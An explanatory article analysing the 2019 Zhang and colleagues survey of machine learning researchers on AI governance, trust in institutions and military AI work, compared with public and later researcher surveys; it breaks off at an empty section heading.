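# What Machine Learning Researchers Said About AI Ethics and Governance: The 2019 Survey by Zhang and Colleagues

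## Who was surveyed, and how should the answers be read?

In September and October 2019, Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Cornell University, and five co-authors surveyed machine learning researchers about the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Zhang's co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and at Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The team asked which AI problems need careful management, which institutions researchers trust with advanced AI, whether researchers should do military work, and what they should review or share when they publish. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers of 524 people.

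Most earlier surveys of AI researchers had asked for forecasts, such as when machines would outperform people at some task. Zhang and colleagues asked for opinions on governance because they expected the people who build the technology to influence how societies control it. Researchers work closely enough with AI to notice new risks and devise technical remedies. They can also choose employers whose values they share and put pressure on their current ones. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer vision project. The team also had in mind that scientists had helped shape the rules for nuclear weapons and for chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

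### The sample

The team recruited researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICML, two large general conferences on machine learning. Two groups had papers at the 2018 conferences. A third group had papers at the 2015 conferences and had already taken part in a 2016 survey. Members of this third group had agreed twice to answer questions about AI, so they are probably more interested in the subject than the average author. The published results pool all three groups.

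Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card in a lottery, so the expected payment was $25 for a task that took a median of 17.4 minutes. The questionnaire also covered forecasts of AI progress and where people wanted to work, and the team reported those results separately.

Since 83% of the invited researchers did not respond, how well the results represent the whole group depends largely on whether they differed from those who did. The team drew a random sample of 446 non-respondents and looked up their careers online, as it did for the respondents. The h-index in the table measures output and citations. A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each.

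| | Respondents | Sampled non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Current PhD students | 33% | 20% |
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Men | 91% | 89% |
| Work in North America | 54% | 59% |
| Work in Europe | 33% | 28% |
| Work in Asia | 12% | 12% |

Some people hold both an academic and an industry post, so those shares add up to more than 100%. Respondents were more junior and more likely to work in academia than the people who did not reply to the email. In a regression that included all the characteristics, a lower h-index and an academic job still predicted a reply, but PhD enrolment was no longer a statistically significant predictor.

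### What stands behind a score

The survey had 524 respondents, but most of its figures are based on fewer answers. To keep the questionnaire short, the team showed each person a random selection of items from most lists.

| Question | Items each person saw | Answers per item |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of AI governance challenges | 5 of 13 | 147–179 |
| Trust in institutions | 5 from a longer list | 99–134 for most |
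| Support for military uses of AI | 2 of 3 | 281–306 |
| Sharing of research components | 3 of 7 | 143–174 |

Some of the groups answering the trust question were also smaller. The team asked only people who did research in the United States or China to rate the two countries' militaries, and the figures it compares with the public's come from 56 and 60 answers by researchers in the United States. Chance alone decided who rated what, so the selection doesn't bias the averages, but the small groups make them less precise.

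Respondents rated each governance challenge from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important), and each institution from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). An item's importance or trust score is its mean rating. Each score has a standard error, which measures how much the score would vary across samples of the same size, and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. The standard error is about 0.05 for most of the challenges, so a score of 2.50 has an interval of about 2.40 to 2.60. Trust scores are less precise; the US military's has a standard error of 0.10, so its interval is about 0.4 wide, more than an eighth of the scale.

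Comparing two scores takes more care, since both are uncertain. Treating them as independent, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Two scores with standard errors of 0.05 need to be about 0.14 apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, or about 0.28 apart if the standard errors are 0.10. The researchers' five highest-rated challenges are all within 0.06 of one another, so their order means very little. The 13 challenges also form 78 pairs, and a few of those would pass the test by chance. Zhang and colleagues corrected their regressions for this with the Holm method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

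Breakdowns by background are even less reliable, because only 17 to 31 people with a Chinese undergraduate degree rated each challenge, and the standard errors in that group reach 0.18. Only large differences between Chinese-educated and American-educated researchers deserve attention.

Almost every question had an "I don't know" option. The team replaced these answers, and missing ones, with the overall mean, and where they exceeded 10% it added a marker for them to the regressions. Filled-in answers have no spread of their own, which makes the standard errors slightly too small. They can also pull scores towards the middle. The survey of the American public that the team used for comparison followed the same rule, and its answer counts, in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, make it possible to check the effect. Among Americans who gave an opinion, confidence in the US military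 to develop AI averages 1.59, while the published score is 1.56. For NATO, where 21% answered "I don't know", the average is 1.14 and the published score is 1.17. These shifts are small, and they are probably smaller among the researchers, at least on the military questions, where only about 4 to 5% chose "I don't know".

### The two comparison surveys

The comparison with the public uses a survey reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020). The polling firm YouGov conducted it between June 6 and 14, 2018, about 15 months before the researchers answered. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its online panel and narrowed them to 2,000 by matching on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers to resemble the US adult population. Each person again saw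 5 of 13 challenges, but the larger sample gave each challenge 738 to 807 ratings and standard errors of only 0.02 or 0.03.

The public survey covers Americans, while almost half of the researchers worked outside North America, so a gap between the two groups may reflect nationality as well as expertise. The questions also differed. Researchers saw one line per challenge, while the public read a paragraph of explanation, often with a description of what might go wrong, and estimated how likely the problem was before rating its importance.

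| Item | What the public read in 2018 | What researchers read in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| US–China rivalry | Prevent escalation of an "arms race", with a warning about cyber and nuclear accidents | Reduce risks from "competition over AI" |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban their use | Develop treaties to prevent their misuse |
| Critical system failure | Accidents that some fear could kill 10% or more of all humans | Failures such as a regional power outage lasting days or a trillion-dollar market crash |
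| Trust | Confidence in an institution to develop AI, or to manage it | Trust in an institution, supposing it could strongly shape advanced AI |

The evidence is mixed on whether the more alarming text raised the public's ratings. The public rated the failure that might kill a tenth of humanity as slightly less important than a milder-sounding item about AI systems acting against their users' values. Zhang and Dafoe took this to mean that people give lower ratings to dangers they think are unlikely. Either way, the wording could easily account for a difference of a tenth of a point between researchers and the public on one of these reworded items.

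To measure change over time, the team used the 2016 researcher survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 conferences and received 352 replies (21%) in May and June 2016. They asked mostly for forecasts, and essentially only one question overlaps with the 2019 survey's governance questions. It asks how much priority society should give to AI safety research, but the definition of safety research changed between the two surveys. Some people answered both surveys, so the samples are not independent, but the team did not follow one fixed group from 2016 to 2019.

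### Is a conference sample good enough?

Critics have objected to this way of sampling AI researchers, most pointedly in response to a later and much larger survey of 2,778 researchers. Katja Grace, the lead author of the 2016 survey, ran it with her organisation AI Impacts. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the organisers had left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Mitchell had ignored her own invitation, as she does most requests for extra work from strangers. She suspected that the people who reply get less email or are keen to be heard, and so tend to be junior.

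Both points apply to the 2019 survey. The first applies more strongly, because Zhang's team used only two venues, while Grace's had by then widened its list. The 2019 survey asked about AI ethics but recruited no one through the ethics conferences, so it measures what machine learning researchers in general think, and ethics specialists may well think differently. Mitchell's guess about junior people closely fits the 2019 figures.

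Zhang and colleagues wrote that they saw no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias", and that their survey had more respondents, a higher response rate and wider global coverage than the others they had reviewed. The claim about response rates is hard to reconcile with the 21% that Grace and colleagues achieved in 2016. A year later, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2022) summarised the survey in an extended abstract, also titled *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They again listed the differences between respondents and non-respondents, but did not repeat the statement about response bias.

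If the 446 non-respondents are typical, about 70% of everyone the team contacted worked in academia, compared with 80% of those who replied. Academic and industry scores differ by no more than about 0.2 points on any challenge, so ten percentage points too many academics would shift a score by roughly 0.02, which is less than one standard error. PhD students were overrepresented by a similar amount, so even if they rated an item 0.3 points higher than everyone else, the shift would be about 0.03. The reassurance looks fair for the characteristics that the team measured.

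Nobody knows, however, what the non-respondents thought. If they cared less about governance and would have scored an item 0.3 points lower on average, the true average for all 3,030 people would be about 0.25 below the published one. That is a difference of five standard errors, and comparing h-indexes would not reveal it. People's views can affect whether they respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined the later survey after reading its questions, which he thought were written from the viewpoint of people worried about human extinction. The 2019 governance questions are much less speculative, so they probably deterred fewer people, but researchers bored by the subject had little reason to spend 17 minutes on it. The safest findings are those with margins too large for a bias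 of this size to reverse.

Zhang and colleagues also conceded that their sampling frame may lean towards machine learning over other kinds of AI, and towards theory over applied work. Industry researchers who build products publish less at these conferences, so they may be underrepresented. This gap matters because the survey's rationale rests partly on researchers' power over their employers, and many of those best placed to use that power are the most likely to be missing.

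### Funding and access to the data

Four funders paid for the research: the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the Open Philanthropy Project through a grant to Oxford, the CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars Program and the Minerva Research Initiative. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund began with $27 million from the Knight Foundation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and other donors, according to Robohub's *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics*. Open Philanthropy also helped fund AI Impacts, and critics of the later survey cited such links as a possible source of bias.

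Minerva was a US Department of Defense programme that, according to the National Academies, gave grants for unclassified academic social science on security. The department had closed it by April 2025, according to Evans (2025), a researcher who lost projects in the cuts. The University of Pennsylvania's Omnia reported that Michael Horowitz, one of the survey's authors, led a $1.04 million Minerva project on autonomous systems, ethics and trust. The department thus helped pay for a survey that asked researchers how far they trusted the military. Their answers were unflattering, so it is hard to argue that the funding biased them in the department's favour.

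The team registered its analysis plan in advance on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report the most striking. It published detailed breakdowns by group but not individual answers, because it had promised respondents privacy and, in a population this small, a combination of workplace, country and citation count could identify someone. The data and code for the 2018 public survey are open, so outsiders can recalculate the public's scores under different assumptions. However, they cannot reweight the researchers' answers to correct for the extra PhD students, or compare the people who had also answered in 2016 with the rest.

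## Which problems did researchers rank highest, whom did they trust, and did the public agree?

Researchers in the 2019 survey thought almost all of the listed AI governance challenges needed careful management, scoring 12 of the 13 above 2 ("somewhat important"). The American public rated most of them about as highly or slightly higher. The two groups disagreed much more about whom to trust, especially about the US military.

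### The 13 governance challenges

Respondents rated how important it is for tech companies and governments to manage each issue carefully over the next 10 years. The last column shows the researchers' score minus the public's.

| Governance challenge | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice bias | 2.59 | 2.53 | +0.06 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 | +0.02 |
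| Critical system failure | 2.57 | 2.47 | +0.10 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 | −0.07 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 | −0.03 |
| Digital manipulation | 2.47 | 2.53 | −0.06 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 | −0.11 |
| Disease diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 | −0.07 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 | −0.19 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 | −0.20 |
| Technological unemployment | 2.27 | 2.50 | −0.23 |
| Hiring bias | 2.18 | 2.54 | −0.36 |
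| US–China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 | −0.75 |

In a regression, Zhang and colleagues compared the other challenges with one of the researchers' top three. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only value alignment, technological unemployment, hiring bias and US–China competition were reliably lower. The remaining challenges, from cyber attacks (2.40) to criminal justice bias (2.59), are best treated as one group. Criminal justice bias was certainly among the problems researchers took most seriously, but it would be wrong to report it as their top concern.

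Some differences further down the list are statistically clear. The wording of the hiring and criminal justice items differed only in the field where people use the AI, yet researchers scored criminal justice 0.41 higher, a gap of about five standard errors. Perhaps they thought a biased sentencing decision does more damage than a biased hiring decision, but nobody asked them why. The public scored the two items almost equally.

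The public gave the 13 problems nearly equal scores, all between 2.47 and 2.62. Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans' ratings differed more between groups of people than between problems. About 85% of people over 73 called each problem very important, compared with 40% of people under 38. People with computer science or engineering degrees gave lower ratings than people without them.

### Which gaps with the public are real?

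The paper does not give standard errors for the gaps between researchers and the public, so the calculations below apply the formula for independent scores to its published figures.

- US–China competition: the gap is 2.52 − 1.77 = 0.75. Its standard error is √(0.07² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.076, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.90.
- Critical system failure: the gap is 2.57 − 2.47 = 0.10. Its standard error is √(0.05² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.058, so the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.21.

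The US–China gap is almost ten standard errors wide, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Zhang and colleagues wrote that researchers gave slightly more importance than the public to critical failure, criminal justice bias and autonomous vehicles, but each of those three gaps is less than two standard errors wide and might be due to chance.

Their summary also leaves out cyber attacks, where the gap does pass the test. It lists value alignment, unemployment and hiring bias as issues that researchers rated significantly lower than the public did. Researchers scored cyber attacks 0.19 below the public, a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, so the statistical evidence for it is slightly stronger than for the gap on value alignment. The wording may have contributed, since the public read a longer description that mentioned attacks that shut down power grids or hospital networks, as the Centre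 for the Governance of AI's questionnaire shows.

Across the 13 items, researchers' scores average 2.40 and the public's average 2.54. Some of this gap probably reflects who works in machine learning. Among the researchers, men rated the challenges 0.28 points lower than women and other respondents, after adjustment for the issue, workplace and country. Only about one researcher in ten was not a man, so this estimate rests on a few dozen people, but it remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the women missing from the sample would have answered like those in it, a sample with equal numbers of men and women would raise the researchers' average by about 0.12, most of the gap. Age may also contribute, because younger Americans gave lower ratings and the typical researcher, who finished a first degree around 2009, was probably in their early thirties.

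None of this explains the result on US–China competition. Zhang and colleagues suggested that their phrasing might be responsible, because researchers may have thought the risks real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would reduce them. That could explain why the item came so far below the other 12. It explains the gap with the public less convincingly, because the public answered the same question about careful management. The description shown to the public, of an arms race that might end in nuclear accidents, seems a likelier cause of the gap, though it would need to have had a very large effect.

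The gap also remains among researchers with American undergraduate degrees, who scored US–China competition at 1.90, far below the American public's score. Researchers with Chinese degrees scored it at 2.26, and those with European degrees at 1.59. Only 17 Chinese-educated researchers rated the item, and the difference between their score and the American-educated group's is not statistically significant.

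Place of education mattered more clearly for surveillance. Researchers educated in Europe (42 people) scored it at 2.81, compared with 2.50 for those educated in the United States (30) and 2.10 for those educated in China (27). The difference between Europe and China is nearly four standard errors, so it is probably real, even allowing for the many comparisons possible. The difference between the United States and China is just under two standard errors, so it is less certain.

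### Present harms and catastrophic risks

The importance scores are poor evidence in the debate over whether AI policy should prioritize present harms, such as biased decisions and surveillance, over possible catastrophes, such as human extinction or the loss of control over advanced AI. No item in the survey named extinction or loss of control.

Value alignment was the item closest to catastrophic risk, and it ranked tenth. But the item was about making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which could cover anything from an unreliable product to a system that escapes human control. Critical system failure ranked third, but the examples that researchers saw were a regional power outage and a market crash. These rankings therefore don't show whether researchers dismissed catastrophic risk or took it very seriously.

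The ten-year horizon also makes the alignment score harder to interpret. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which covers the forecasting half of the same survey, reported that researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. A researcher who worried about such machines could reasonably have given alignment a lower score for the 2020s. A majority also wanted more AI safety research, which suggests that they did not dismiss the problem.

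Extinction did appear in the forecasting half of the survey, as an example of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI. The median respondent gave that outcome a 2% probability, and gave 20% to an extremely good one. These estimates don't settle how much effort the risk deserves, because people who agree on a 2% chance of such an outcome could still disagree about whether it justifies drastic action.

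In later surveys, the level of concern about AI catastrophe depended heavily on the question asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues' *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

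In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had written AI papers in an online archive. About 7.6% started the questionnaire, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The sample was much larger than the 2019 survey's and included researchers well beyond two conferences, but the lower response rate raises the risk of self-selection. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, with up to three per answer.

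| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| International competition and conflict | 0.2% |

The team presented the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention extinction receives in the media and policy. Karanam went further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering that the survey "suggests not". That is too strong, because people named only their greatest worry, and the figure doesn't show how many would have put extinction second or third. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about fraud or unemployment this year.

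The narrow categories also make every worry look rare. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment each had a separate code. These five codes add up to 12%, though some answers may have received more than one of them. The survey does show that few researchers put extinction first in mid-2024, and that no other single worry dominated.

Almost no one mentioned international competition in these unprompted answers, which fits its last place in 2019. Bias is harder to compare, because the 2019 survey asked about bias in particular uses, while the later one let people raise it themselves, and 8% of women and 4% of men did.

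Researchers and the public still broadly agreed about harms. When O'Donovan and colleagues offered a list of possible negative effects taken from a 2023 survey of the British public, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers were more positive about the benefits. About 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compared AI practitioners with the public, found the same pattern. In that study, 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, and inaccurate information remained a leading concern.

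### Whom did researchers trust?

Researchers rated how much they would trust each institution to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests. The public rated its confidence in institutions to develop or manage AI, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Institution | Researchers' trust | Public: develop AI | Public: manage AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations | 2.12 | not asked | 1.35 |
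| International research body like CERN | 2.08 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| European Union | 1.98 | not asked | not asked |
| United Nations | 1.74 | not asked | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44 | not asked |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| US military | 0.73 (US-based researchers) | 1.56 | not asked |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | not asked | not asked |

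CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, and Baidu is a Chinese technology company. The public rated OpenAI as an example of a non-profit research organisation, but by the time researchers answered, OpenAI had announced a for-profit arm with capped returns. The table shows the public's two answers separately because the paper's combined scores are inconsistent with them. Facebook's combined score is 0.78, which is lower than both of the scores it is supposed to average.

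Zhang and colleagues described researchers' trust in scientific and international organisations as high. This is fair relative to the other institutions, but it shouldn't suggest great confidence. Only the scientific associations and the CERN-like body scored above 2, which means "a fair amount" of trust on the survey's scale, and the UN scored below 2.

The most trusted institutions also had little power over AI, as the paper points out. Scientific associations are researchers' own professional bodies, and the CERN-like organisation was hypothetical, so it had no record of failures. Companies and governments had already made decisions about AI, some unpopular. The ranking may partly show that researchers trust institutions less once those institutions have made decisions that people can criticise.

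Researchers working in the United States trusted the EU (1.91) and the UN (1.77) more than the US government (1.11), so the preference for international bodies did not come only from Europeans supporting their own institutions.

Researchers and the public disagreed most about the military. Researchers based in the United States gave the US military an average score of 0.73, below "not too much" trust, while the public gave it 1.56. Although the group of researchers was small (56), the gap of 0.83 is nearly eight standard errors and is probably too large for the change of question to explain. Academics may have pulled the researchers' score down. Among those who rated the US military, academics averaged 0.54 and industry researchers 1.00, but even the industry average is well below the public's.

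The public's confidence in the military was moderate. Americans gave it a score of 1.56, tied with university researchers for the highest of any institution. Zhang and Dafoe found that only 49% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to develop AI. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the score reflects the military's general standing, since 83% of Americans in another survey trusted it to act in the public interest. Researchers seem to have judged the military differently on AI, and most also opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons.

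Researchers educated in China trusted technology companies more than American-educated researchers did. They gave Chinese companies an average of 1.29 and Western companies 1.56, while American-educated researchers gave them 0.46 and 1.16. Both groups trusted Western companies more, but the gap was much wider among American-educated researchers. Chinese-educated researchers gave the Chinese government an average of 1.30, and American-educated researchers gave it 0.14. Only 14 and 27 people, respectively, gave those ratings, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

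### Whom would people trust now?

Researchers were still uneasy about corporate power in 2024, when a majority of those surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought that the technology industry has too much influence on AI research priorities. Two thirds thought that the creators of AI systems should be accountable for the systems' effects. These questions differ too much from the 2019 ones to show whether trust in particular companies rose or fell.

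*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) provides better recent evidence about the American public. It reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that the research organisation RAND ran in March and April 2025. In the survey, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% rated it 10.

Respondents chose whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above." Multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships ranked highest among the actors listed, above private firms and the US government.

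Sargent and colleagues treated "none of the above" as a sign that people had no opinion or preferred not to answer. It could equally mean that respondents distrusted every option, which would fit the low scores the public gave in the 2018 survey. The success of multinational partnerships looks surprising given the UN's 1.06 in that survey, but it is weak evidence that Americans have come to trust existing international institutions. An unnamed partnership, like a hypothetical CERN for AI, has no history to put people off, and RAND asked for a favourite instead of a rating.

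Americans supported partnerships but also cared about competition with China. In the same survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, while those who cared more about monitoring tended to favour multinational partnerships. The 2018 survey had asked about preventing an arms race, so the high score for that item cannot distinguish Americans who wanted less competition from those who wanted to win it.

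## What military work did researchers oppose, and what did they say they would do about it?

Researchers in the 2019 survey had little trust in militaries but did not object to all military work. About three quarters opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. They were divided on surveillance, and more supported than opposed work on military logistics. Almost a third of those who rated weapons work said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation took it up. When Google took on military contracts, reporters found only a few employees who left in protest.

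### The dispute over Project Maven

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that could classify objects and people in drone footage. Google signed an 18-month contract that September, and many of its employees found out only when word spread inside the company in late February 2018. Gizmodo (2018) reported that some thought humans, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work, and that some wanted Google to stay out of military work altogether. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was meant to save lives.

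More than 3,000 employees signed a petition against the project, and the count later passed 4,000, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Her division was still pursuing another Pentagon contract, a cloud computing deal called JEDI that was worth billions of dollars.

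### Attitudes to three kinds of work

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported or opposed researchers working on three uses of AI for the military or intelligence agencies of the country where the respondent did research. Each respondent rated two of the uses on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| Use | Strongly oppose | Somewhat oppose | Neutral | Support | Mean | Answers |
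|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | 16% | 14% | 7% | −1.30 | 306 |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | 21% | 26% | 28% | −0.27 | 289 |
| Military logistics | 6% | 8% | 36% | 44% | 0.46 | 281 |

The remaining 5% or so in each row answered "I don't know" or skipped the question. The standard errors of the means are 0.06 or 0.07, so chance can't explain the order of the three uses. Response bias is also fairly unlikely to explain the majority against weapons work. 17% of the invited researchers replied, and the overall majority would disappear only if about 45% or fewer of the other 83% opposed the work.

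The survey defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human activates them. The logistics item covered storing, buying and transporting "weapons and food", so many researchers were willing to see colleagues help a military move its weapons but not build ones that choose their own targets. The mean response on surveillance is close to zero because supporters and opponents partly cancel out, and only about a quarter of respondents were neutral.

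Attitudes also varied with where people took their first degree.

| Place of undergraduate study | Weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | −1.46 | −0.52 | 0.22 |
| United States | −1.24 | −0.34 | 0.77 |
| China | −0.89 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

All three groups opposed weapons work on average and were most favourable to logistics work. The clearest differences are between Europe and China on weapons and surveillance, and between Europe and the United States on logistics. Each difference is about three standard errors, but the groups contain only 40 to 83 people, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

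Most Chinese-educated researchers were probably judging work for a foreign military, often the American one, because few respondents did research in China. Of the 66 people who rated their trust in the Chinese military elsewhere in the survey, 60 worked in the United States. The Chinese figures therefore should not be read as support for China's military.

Academics and industry researchers had almost identical views on weapons (−1.31 and −1.29). Industry researchers opposed surveillance work more than academics did (−0.54 and −0.19). That gap is just over two standard errors, and some people belong to both groups.

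### What opponents said they would do

People who opposed one of the uses then had to imagine that their own organisation had decided to research it. They could choose any number of actions from a list.

| Action | Opponents of weapons work (225) | Everyone asked about weapons (306) | Everyone asked about surveillance (289) | Everyone asked about logistics (281) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 75% | 55% | 29% | 10% |
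| Express concern to a superior | 69% | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 25% | 13% | 4% |

The first two columns describe the same people as a share of different totals. Of the 225 opponents of weapons work, 42% (94 or 95 people) said they would "resign or threaten to resign". That is 31% of all 306 people who rated weapons work, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 36%. The lower figure is the right one for describing researchers in general. It assumes that none of the people who didn't oppose weapons work would resign, which is reasonable, though the team never asked them.

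Far fewer researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign over surveillance or logistics than over weapons, because fewer opposed those uses and those who did were less willing to take either step. Among opponents, 27% said they would do so over surveillance and about 18% over logistics, though the logistics figure represents only seven people.

Opponents of weapons work more often said they would resign or threaten to resign than speak out publicly, although leaving a job is usually a bigger sacrifice. The inclusion of threats may explain this, since someone can threaten to resign in a private conversation with a manager. It also means the answers don't show how many expected to leave. Most respondents worked in academia, and a third were PhD students. A professor can often refuse a project without giving up the post, and it's unclear what a student would have meant by resigning.

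### Did researchers support Google's withdrawal?

Zhang and colleagues also asked about Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract. Of the 453 people who received the question, 59% supported the decision (38% strongly), 23% were neutral, and 9% opposed it.

The description of Maven was brief and avoided loaded language. Respondents read that Maven "develops and integrates computer vision algorithms to support military operations" and that "some Google employees voiced ethical concerns regarding the project". It did not mention drones or targeting, and doing so might have increased support for withdrawal. But it gave a reason for leaving the project and none for staying, which may also have increased that support.

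Researchers who opposed weapons work more strongly also tended to be more supportive of Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. In a regression, each additional point of opposition on the five-point weapons scale predicted 0.47 more points of support for the withdrawal (standard error 0.07). Adjusting for gender, location and workplace barely changed the figure (0.44). Without those adjustments, the model predicts a Maven score of about 1.3 for someone strongly opposed to weapons work, between "somewhat" and "strongly" supporting the decision. For someone neutral on weapons, it predicts about 0.4, a slight lean towards support.

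Maven's software was closer to the survey's surveillance item than to its weapons item, since both involved analysing images. Yet 59% supported leaving Maven, while only 41% opposed surveillance work. Some of the difference may come from the military setting. It may also be easier to approve of a company turning down a contract than to say other researchers shouldn't do a kind of work at all.

### A more favourable picture from industry

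A survey published the following year by researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, seems at first to contradict these results. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) found that 38% of US AI professionals felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative.

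Aiken and colleagues used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas, and emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020. Only 160 (4%) responded. They resembled the wider group in employer size and location, but Aiken and colleagues warned that the respondents' attitudes might differ. More than half had worked for an employer with Defense Department contracts, and people with that experience were more positive.

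Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the questions. Aiken and colleagues asked about defence-funded projects in general, which could include basic research. They also ran an experiment in which each person read about one hypothetical contract. Of those who read about a US disaster relief project to predict extreme weather, 86% were willing to take part, compared with 42% of those who read about a US battlefield project to give soldiers augmented reality headsets. These percentages are rough because the groups had only 21 and 19 people, but the difference between the two projects was statistically significant when the US and international versions of each were combined.

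The industry respondents also distinguished between uses. When they explained in their own words why someone might refuse defence work, 59% mentioned harm. Resignation was among the least popular responses, perhaps because the battlefield project was much less provocative than a weapon that selects its own targets. Across all the projects, the most common reaction was to express interest in joining (36%), followed by taking no action (24%) and avoiding the work (20%). CSET later compared the results with a second survey and reported that most tech professionals in both were willing to work on Defense Department projects.

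Together, the two surveys suggest that opposition to AI making decisions to kill is strong, and that opposition to other military uses is much weaker. They don't support the idea that AI experts as a group refuse to work with the military.

### How many people actually resigned?

Maven allows a rough comparison between what people say they would do and what they do. About a dozen Google employees had resigned over it by mid-May 2018, according to Gizmodo, and Fortune still reported "at least a dozen" in June. The petition had more than 4,000 signatures, so there were about three resignations for every thousand signatures. In the 2019 survey, about two people said they would resign or threaten to resign over weapons work for every three who said they would sign a petition. For surveillance work, which is closer to Maven, the ratio was still more than two to five.

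The comparison exaggerates the gap. Public counts of resignations leave out private threats and people who left quietly. The signatories were Google employees of all kinds, and the company gave in nine months before the contract ended, so anyone planning to leave later no longer needed to. Some objectors also never join such a company. Several professionals surveyed by Aiken and colleagues said concerns about the Defense Department had affected where they chose to work.

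Even so, the difference is too large to treat 31% as a forecast of how many would leave. It is better evidence of how strongly researchers objected to autonomous weapons. The survey's petition figures look more realistic, because signing a petition takes little effort and thousands of Google employees did it.

Protest did not always work. Some Microsoft employees asked the company to abandon its bid for the JEDI contract in 2018, but Microsoft continued and won it in October 2019, the month Zhang's survey closed.

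### Company policy and employee protest since 2025

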